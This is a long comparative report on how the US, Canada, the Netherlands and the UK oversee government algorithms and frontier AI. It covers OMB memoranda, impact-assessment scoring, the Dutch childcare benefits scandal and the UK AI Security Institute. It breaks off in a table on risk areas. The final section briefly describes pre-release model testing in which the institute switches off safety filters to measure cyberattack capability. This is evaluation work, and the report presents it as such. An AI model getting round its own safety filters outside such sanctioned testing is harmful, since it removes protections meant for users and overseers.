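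*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures. For example, the principle that agencies should be accountable for their AI becomes a form on which a named official accepts the risk.

### The 2020 order

The system began with an executive order that Trump signed in December 2020. It gave agencies nine principles for using AI, such as accuracy and transparency, and required them to publish inventories of their AI uses. Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into law.

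Agencies were slow to comply. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) identified 45 requirements across this order, the AI in Government Act and a 2019 order on American leadership in AI. They searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had met each requirement, and could verify fewer than 40%.

They also found that about 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for their AI regulation had not done so. Nearly half of the agencies they checked for the required inventories had none, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

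The search covered only public documents, so agencies may have done some of the missing work without announcing it. That doesn't excuse the missing inventories, which agencies were required to publish. Lawrence and colleagues blamed a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, as well as vague rules. It was often unclear which agencies had to comply, what counted as AI, and whether an agency that published nothing was breaking the rules or had nothing to report.

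The budget office's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required each agency to have a chief AI officer, so that a named person was responsible. Each agency also had to produce a compliance plan or state in writing that it did not use AI covered by the rules. The memorandum set minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. According to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put these safeguards in place or get an extension.

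### What Trump changed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, the compliance plans and most of the safeguards.

The most important change was to the test for which systems need safeguards. M-24-10 covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects areas such as civil rights, health, or access to government services. Software that advises an official clearly influences the decision, but the agency can argue that the official's own judgement is the principal basis.

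M-25-21 also dropped a duty to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. It gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document their safeguards. The new deadline was 16 months after the old one for broadly similar requirements.

Every agency must still have a chief AI officer, who may also hold another job, such as chief information officer. The officer maintains the inventory, tracks high-impact uses and arranges independent reviews of them. In the largest agencies, the officer is also vice-chair of an AI governance board chaired by the agency's second-in-command.

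A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. OMB and other agencies have since added to these rules:

- In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, told agencies to require in their contracts that large language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts.
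- In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact.
- In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, brought in contract language specifically for AI. It took effect on the 19th and included changes that industry groups had asked for, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

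### A fraud-detection tool under the rules

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy software that scores every claim for fraud and suspends payment on the highest-scoring claims until a caseworker reviews them.

The agency first has to decide whether the tool is high-impact. M-25-21 lists purposes for which OMB presumes AI is high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services. Here the score alone suspends the payment, so the agency could hardly avoid the label. If the score only flagged a claim for a caseworker, who then decided whether to suspend payment, the agency could try to rebut the presumption. An official would have to explain the reasons in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary. The caseworker's involvement would not by itself rebut the presumption, because under OMB's policy AI can be high-impact even with human oversight.

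At the contract stage, the vendor should disclose how it tests the tool and give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation under M-25-22, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase the risk and impact assessments should happen. If the tool also uses a language model to summarise claims, the contract needs the terms on truthfulness and neutrality too, and the agency could then end the contract if the vendor refused to correct a violation.

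As a high-impact use, the tool needs its own entry in the agency's inventory and must meet seven minimum practices. The table gives one way to meet each.

| Minimum practice | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the tool on old claims with known outcomes and count how many honest claimants it flags |
| Impact assessment | Compare the tool with the existing process, examine its data and its effects on privacy and civil rights, and have an uninvolved colleague review the result before an official accepts the risk |
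| Continuing monitoring | Measure the error rate again after a change in benefit rules |
| Staff training | Teach caseworkers what the score means and when to distrust it |
| Human oversight | Let caseworkers overrule the score, and restore payment automatically if nobody reviews a claim in time |
| Appeals | Give affected claimants a prompt human review, through the existing appeals process if there is one |
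| Feedback | Let claimants and caseworkers report problems |

The rules set no minimum accuracy for the tool. Even if testing showed that half the claimants it flagged were honest, an official could still accept the risk and sign off. Canada's system, by contrast, scores each tool and bases the safeguards on that score.

If the agency does everything except set up a way to appeal, M-25-21 requires it to safely stop using the tool, which here would mean returning to the old method of checking claims. However, its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A shortage of staff to hear appeals would not obviously qualify for a waiver. The officer must report any waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish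 a summary. The agency could also run the tool as a small, temporary pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still apply those practices where it can, and let people opt out where possible.

Under M-25-21, each agency judges its own compliance. OMB can ask for its documents, but the memo provides for no outside inspector and no independent body to hear complaints about an agency's AI tools. A claimant whose payment is suspended can appeal, but may never learn that software was involved, which the agency would have had to disclose under the earlier memo, M-24-10.

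### The inventories

The inventories are the best public evidence on federal AI, although agencies write their own entries. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the latest inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. It calculates a 105% increase in total uses from 1,757 in 2024. But late reports from agencies raised the 2024 total to 2,133, according to FedScoop, which makes the increase 69%.

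Part of the growth comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA, the space agency, went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Even without NASA, the government added about 1,000 uses. The growth also began before Trump returned to office. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the number of uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

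Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory (12.3% of the total). In 2024, agencies listed 351 uses that affected rights or safety (16.5%). The share fell partly because of NASA's research projects, almost none of which are high-impact.

The new definition also explains some of it. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the two years. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which helped FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Most of the riskier systems therefore stayed under the rules, but some that could affect people's liberty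 did not.

OPM's advice on hiring may widen the gap. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. By that reasoning, software can summarise job applicants and recommend some without any of the seven safeguards. A benefits agency could make the same argument about its fraud tool.

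OPM has a reasonable point that some agencies were treating all AI in hiring as high-impact, even the drafting of job announcements. But its argument depends on officials having time for a proper review. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An official with hundreds of recommendations to review in a day will probably accept most of them, so in practice the software makes the decision. Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

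### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had to put safeguards in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using any system without them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply.

The deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

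Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since none of these tools sounds like a threat to anyone's rights. But reclassifying a tool lets an agency comply with the rules without adding a safeguard, which is one reason waivers are rare. The Energy Department was one of the few agencies to use a waiver, for a document search tool, though it did not classify that tool as high-impact.

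The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by comparing their faces with a database. A partial government shutdown had limited that department's work for more than 50 days, but it had a year's notice to update its inventory.

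Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Agencies probably wrote many of these entries before the deadline, and a safeguard may exist even if its field is blank. Still, neither the public nor OMB can tell from a blank field whether anyone tested the system.

Compliance has improved since 2022, when many agencies had no inventory. The remaining problem is the quality of the inventories they publish. GAO once reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete their data.

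OMB's guidance also has gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, as of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed only two of ten challenges that a panel of experts had identified in protecting privacy when agencies use AI. For instance, it gave agencies too little direction on separating sensitive information from the rest of a dataset, which would matter for a fraud tool that learns from claimants' medical and income records. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps but cannot force it to do so. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

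### Promoting AI and policing it

OMB can issue one document that applies to the whole executive branch, and every agency needs its goodwill at budget time. A new regulator would take years to gain that much influence. But OMB also has the job of getting agencies to use more AI, which conflicts with its job of regulating that use.

In 2025 the White House described chief AI officers as "change agents" and advocates for AI, but the same officers oversee compliance and grant waivers. In the fraud example, the official who persuaded the agency to buy the tool might also decide whether it can run without an appeals process. OMB has the same conflict. Eric Ueland, its deputy director for management, welcomed the rise in AI use and noted that most large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An office that presents adoption as a success has little reason to look hard for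 systems that should be switched off.

There is a case for having one office both promote and regulate agencies' use of AI. Brookings found that a risk-averse culture and a shortage of skilled staff hold back AI in government. A slow benefits office also harms people. A regulator that only had to prevent harm might block useful tools, because it would be blamed for bad ones but get no credit for good ones. Clear rules can also encourage adoption by showing cautious officials what they are allowed to do. These are good reasons for OMB to write the rules with both aims in mind, but much weaker reasons to let the officials who promote AI judge whether agencies have followed them. The Netherlands has given part of that work to an outside supervisor.

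A second difficulty is that the president can fire OMB's director at will, so the office is poorly placed to stop a use of AI that the president wants. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has used AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. If the AI wrongly flagged a grant, OMB would have to enforce its safeguards against a policy it is also supposed to advance.

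OMB is also small, with several hundred staff for the entire federal government, few of whom work on AI. Until this summer, one person, Greg Barbaccia, was both the federal chief information officer and OMB's chief AI officer. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in July that he was leaving, in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*. With so few people, OMB can read agencies' reports but can hardly inspect thousands of systems.

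Some of the most dangerous uses are outside its rules. M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. Those agencies and the Pentagon also don't have to list their individual uses in the inventory. They have their own policies, such as a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The need for secrecy justifies some of these exemptions, since a public list of military AI would help an adversary, but it doesn't justify weaker outside checks. In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

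## How Canada and the Netherlands oversee government algorithms

Canada, like the United States, regulates government algorithms from inside the executive, but its rules get stricter as a system's risk score rises. The Netherlands relies more on an independent authority that can investigate and fine ministries. That authority received extra money and staff to oversee algorithms in 2023, after the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or careless claimants.

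### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that approves spending and sets management rules for Canadian departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. It covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

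Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers simple rule-based software, and even a tool that only summarises a client's file for the officer who decides. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that the summary is not the "principal basis" for the decision, as an American agency might.

A Canadian department has to fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system. It fills it in again before launch and publishes the final result. It must also consult its lawyers at the concept stage. If it buys proprietary software, it has to keep the right to test the software and to let outside auditors examine it. These rights would be hard to get later if the contract left them out.

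### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers give a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about the effects on people for up to 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation answers, which cover matters such as consultation, data quality and privacy, add up to at most 77 points.

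The current score then depends on a single threshold:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

The current score divided by 169 gives a percentage, which determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% or higher.

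A benefits agency that wants to use software to score claims for fraud needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction, because the threshold is 80%, or 61.6 points.

| Version of the project | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud tool with 61 mitigation points | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| The same tool with one more point | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
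| A riskier tool with the same mitigation | 120 | 62 | 102 | 60% | III |

One extra point, perhaps for consulting another group, gives the first tool a 15% deduction, which moves it down a level. The riskier tool gets the same deduction but stays at Level III. A Level III project can drop to Level II only if its raw score is below about 100.

The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. But a department that promises better safeguards may then have fewer obligations, even though a wrongly suspended payment would hurt the claimant just as much. Safeguards that the directive requires because of the level do not lower it. The department has to complete a new assessment to change the level.

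Two other features make the scores less reliable. First, the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a system can look safer because a department could not answer a risk question. Second, the weights make the level depend heavily on things other than harm. A system with the maximum score for effects on people and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. Few real systems would score like that, since software with severe effects usually handles personal data too.

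The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that helps prioritise employment insurance work lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system got no deduction and was rated Level I, with no peer review or notice to clients.

### What each level requires

The main duties in the directive's 2023 text were as follows. The "deputy head" is the most senior civil servant in a department.

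| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with published findings | At least one expert, with published findings | At least two experts, with published findings |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice to clients | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | Notice, plus published documentation on the system |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
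| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation of a refusal |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

With the extra mitigation point, the agency could therefore use the fraud tool without a human making the final decision or the deputy head approving the system. It would still need to give claimants an explanation and get an expert reviewer.

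The department chooses that reviewer, who can be an academic, an official from another public body or a paid contractor. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says the department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. Publication gives reviewers some reason to be careful, but a department can still pick a reviewer who is likely to be sympathetic.

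The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed stricter duties. Clients would get notice even at Level I, and an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, would approve systems at the two lower levels. Staff would also have to record complaints and each time they overruled the software, and use these records to correct problems.

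### Coverage and compliance

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020, unless the departments have significantly changed them since. It also excludes research, national security systems and software that only applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. It covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. The most important gap is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax agency, which is exempt because of its founding act.

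Departments were slow to start completing algorithmic assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early on that only one had been completed, by the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 the total had reached 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group. Nearly half concerned the immigration department, according to the group's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

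It is hard to say how many assessments there should have been. The government's first AI Register, from November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Many of those would not need an assessment, because they help staff write or search and make no decisions about clients. But internal use does not automatically exempt a system, since the directive also protects federal employees and job applicants.

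The secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. The 2023 directive let the Treasury Board respond to noncompliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, Canada's main law on public spending, but set no fixed penalty. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide technology review board for an exception. Nobody outside the executive enforces the directive, but people can challenge a decision in court. The Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, can investigate privacy complaints but can generally only make recommendations to departments.

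The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has tried to improve its oversight. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed partly to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the secretariat had not been able to verify compliance enough. The review proposed that a senior official sign a report on each system before launch, and that the secretariat publish an annual summary. It also proposed defining unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime.

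The review led to amendments on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, they strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, and added more detailed questions to the questionnaire. The review had also proposed dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that no other government software had to meet it, though this would leave outsiders with less to check.

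The AI Register fills some of the gap. Officials compiled it from sources that included impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests. A department therefore cannot keep a system off the register just by not submitting a form, but officials could only find systems that were already documented somewhere. The Canadian government consulted on improving the register in early 2026 and planned to report on the consultation in the autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

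Das and colleagues argue that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Its entries describe what the software does but include little about how much discretion officials keep, how they are trained or how they handle uncertain results. Someone refused a permit could learn from the register that a tool exists but not how to challenge its influence. The study examined the wording of the entries and did not test the systems or watch officials use them, so the safeguards may be better than the entries suggest.

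### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim an allowance from the tax administration, which pays in advance and checks the details later. From 2013 the administration used a model that gave each application a risk score. The administration trained the model on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and staff checked the highest-scoring new applications by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International said in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that these staff received no information on why an application had scored highly.

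The score only selected people for scrutiny, and the harm came mostly from how officials then treated them. If a parent could not document a small part of the childcare costs, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They also denied many parents a payment plan by labelling them deliberate fraudsters. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach to repayments until October 2019.

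DutchNews.nl's *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog* (2023) reports that thousands of parents were falsely accused between 2004 and 2019. As more people have come forward, the government has recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. Officials did not identify all of these parents through the model, which did not exist for the first nine years. The affair brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021.

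The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) opened an investigation in 2019 and published its findings in July 2020. It found that the tax administration had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. According to Security Management's *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht*, the AP concluded that the practice was unlawful and discriminatory and violated privacy law.

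In December 2021 the AP fined the tax administration €2.75 million. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud, many without good reason. These were record fines for the AP, but they were small next to the compensation, and the state was in effect paying itself. The finding of discrimination probably mattered more, because it came from a body that ministers could not instruct.

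It also came late, after most of the damage had been done. The tax administration had stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, more than three years before the first fine. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, had criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in 2017 but can only make recommendations.

Canada's directive would not cover a similar case involving the country's child benefit, because it excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays that benefit. The rule that a human must make the final decision would not have been enough either, since Dutch officials did review the high-scoring applications. Bias testing and a duty to explain each refusal would have been more likely to help, because parents often could not find out what they had done wrong.

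### The ruling against SyRI

In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped another fraud-detection system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). A 2014 law let public bodies pool their data on an area's residents, including work, tax, benefit, debt and housing records. Software searched the data for combinations that suggested fraud and flagged those residents to the authorities for possible investigation. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem neighbourhoods.

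Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection. The District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but found that the law did not fairly balance it against the intrusion. Nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and residents were not told that it had processed their data. The judges did not ban risk scoring in general, and the government did not appeal.

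An internal regulator would have struggled to reach this result, because it required the power to overrule both Parliament, which had passed the law, and the ministers who supported the system. The court had that power, but a court can act only if somebody has the money and patience to sue, and the law had been in force for about five years by the time of the ruling.

### The Dutch algorithm supervisor

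The Dutch coalition agreement of December 2021 promised a supervisor that would check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. The government gave the job to the data protection authority (AP), with an extra €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year, according to the interior ministry's *Inrichtingsnota algoritmetoezichthouder* (2022). The AP set up a Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight in January 2023.

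The new department has limited powers. The law firm Loyens & Loeff did not expect it to get enforcement powers of its own at first, and existing regulators still handle individuals' questions about algorithms, according to the firm's *Introduction new algorithm regulator and implications for financial sector*. The department's tasks include spotting risks that cut across sectors, helping existing supervisors work together and developing common guidance, according to Competition Policy International's *Netherlands sets up new algorithms regulator*.

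The rest of the AP does have such powers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, it can hear complaints, demand documents from a ministry, order the ministry to stop using personal data and impose fines. These powers cover nearly every algorithm that makes decisions about individuals, but not algorithms that use no personal data, such as one that predicts where a dyke needs repair.

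The department therefore mostly produces analysis and advice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)'s *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023) covers everything from a single fixed formula to neural networks, much as Canada's directive does. In July 2025 the AP published guidance on when human intervention in an automated decision is meaningful. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. This requires more than clicking "approve", which could satisfy the letter of a rule that a human makes the final decision.

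The AP is also short of money. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Jaarplan 2023* (2023) projected that the regulator's total budget would rise from €35 million in 2023 to €42 million in 2026, but said that the regulator needed about €100 million a year. The AP is not a neutral judge of its own needs, but its budget has to cover oversight of companies as well as the state, and the government it investigates sets that budget.

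### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies use it to describe their algorithms, including each one's purpose, data and legal basis. Ministers have urged public bodies to take part, but no general law has required it.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, reported that 70 central government organisations were using, testing or developing 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of the systems were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Some of the systems were still experiments and others posed little danger, but an algorithm could have been involved in a claimant's case even if the claimant found nothing in the register.

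The Court of Audit got its figures by asking the organisations directly, and they had a legal duty to cooperate. Britain had more success with its own register once departments had a list of tools and a deadline. An outside auditor could supply such a list and check whether departments had left anything out.

### How the EU AI Act divides supervision

The EU AI Act will put Dutch public bodies under stricter rules. It classifies software that decides who gets or must repay public benefits as high-risk. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register its use in an EU database and assign competent people to oversee it.

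Most of these duties do not apply yet. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that EU negotiators agreed to apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including benefits software, from 2 December 2027. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance. The act's bans on a few practices, including some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

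National authorities oversee high-risk systems, while the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. In 2024 the AP and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority recommended that the AP supervise most stand-alone high-risk uses and that existing product regulators supervise AI in products such as lifts and toys. Financial regulators would supervise AI in their own sector. The AP also keeps its powers under the GDPR, so it does not have to wait until 2027 to act on a discriminatory benefits model.

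If a Dutch city used a chatbot built on a general-purpose model to assess benefit claims, the AI Office would be responsible for the model, the AP for how the city used it, and the courts for a claimant's appeal. Each has a clear legal role, but a claimant may struggle to work out where to complain.

### Inside or outside the executive

The best argument for an overseer inside government is that it can act early. The Canadian secretariat can shape a system while it is still being planned, when it is easy to remove a variable or add an appeals process, whereas an outside authority often learns of a system only when somebody complains. The secretariat also knows how departments buy software, and it can require contract terms that allow later testing. Ministers can withhold approval for a Level IV system.

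The evidence for this argument is mostly about procedure. Canadian departments publish assessments and peer reviews before launch, but there is little evidence of how many harmful systems the process has stopped or changed. Such successes would be hard to see, because a department that abandons a bad idea early has no final assessment to publish. The power to withhold approval is also limited, because at Level III the head of the department that wants the system decides, and only Level IV requires approval from outside the department.

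Outside oversight is most useful when the government is committed to the system under review. Dutch ministers were under political pressure to crack down on benefit fraud, and an official who reported to them would have found it hard to condemn the methods used. The AP could publicly find that the tax administration had discriminated, and the court could end SyRI. Canada's secretariat has no comparable record of publicly confronting a department.

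The complaint about lateness also applies to the Netherlands. For about a decade, the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for misuse of the grant for those living away from home. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education and to those who lived close to their parents, and students with a migration background came under suspicion more often as a result. Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, when the AP's algorithm department was already six months old. The AP declared the practice discriminatory and unlawful in November 2024, around the time the government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students.

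Outsiders can raise objections before a system starts. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on draft laws, warned before SyRI began that it was hard to think of any personal data that the proposal would exclude. The government went ahead anyway. Early warnings therefore need to come with a way to make the government respond, such as a rule that a system cannot start until the government has answered the objections in public.

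Canada's assessments would make this kind of check practical because departments already record their answers before a system launches. An independent authority could examine the assessments for high-impact systems and ask for proof. The workload would be manageable at first, since departments had published only 22 assessments in total by August 2024. The authority would also need a way to find systems with no assessment, and the right to inspect the tax agency.

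## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most capable models that companies build, often before the public can use them, whereas the Canadian and Dutch overseers deal with software that the state itself runs. The Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

### Growth since 2023

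Rishi Sunak turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, then only a few months old, into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By February 2024 the team had hired 23 researchers since October and begun testing models before release, according to the AI Security Institute's publications list. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, described a technical team of more than 30 and announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models the institute tests. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and was still hiring.

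Its budget has grown too. The original £100 million was meant to last until 2030. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing and technical standards. That is almost two years of the existing budget, though the yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last.

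Ollie Ilott, now the AI Taskforce's senior official, was the institute's first director. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, later served as interim director. The directors are now Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI when the institute began, and Nate Burnikell, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office after DSIT was abolished in July 2026, although its website still listed DSIT as its parent at the end of November.

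### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee to explain what would change.

The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crime and security. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open-weight (anyone can download and run them) or closed (they stay on the developer's servers). He kept the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI within the institute's remit.

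The remit changed less than the new name suggests, since the UK government's founding paper had already put safety, security and open-source systems in scope. Accounts differ on whether the remit grew or shrank. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate, whereas Beaumont, writing for the AI Security Institute at the end of 2025, called it "clearer" and "more focused". Both are partly right, because the institute added crime to its remit and dropped bias.

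In practice the institute has continued some research that has little to do with national security. Since the renaming it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The clearest loss is work on discrimination. Critics had complained in the institute's first year that its methods neglected bias and fairness, and Kyle made that neglect official policy in his letter.

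The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. According to Kyle, the partners would assess scientific capabilities that have both civilian and military uses, which is testing, not weapons development. But an institute that works closely with defence and intelligence agencies will probably have more results it cannot publish.

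### How a test works

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next month and is willing to let the institute test it first.

No British law sets out what a developer must provide, so the institute and the developer first agree on which version of the model the institute can access, for how long and with which safeguards switched on, and on what it may publish. A partnership can cover more than a single test. The one with Microsoft, which the institute announced in May 2026, includes evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can cope with AI.

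The developer then gives the institute's staff access to the model, which may not be the finished version. For its alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the institute used a pre-release snapshot. If the developer keeps training the model afterwards, the results may not fully apply to the version customers get.

For some tests, the institute also switches off safety filters. If a model refuses every request for help with hacking, testers learn little about how well it could hack if somebody got around the refusal. Ordinary customers could not run these tests, so special access is valuable even after a model's release.

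What staff test depends on the risk. The institute's main areas include the following.

| Risk area | What testers want to know | Example of the institute's work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can a model help with a cyberattack? | Simulated attacks that take many steps |
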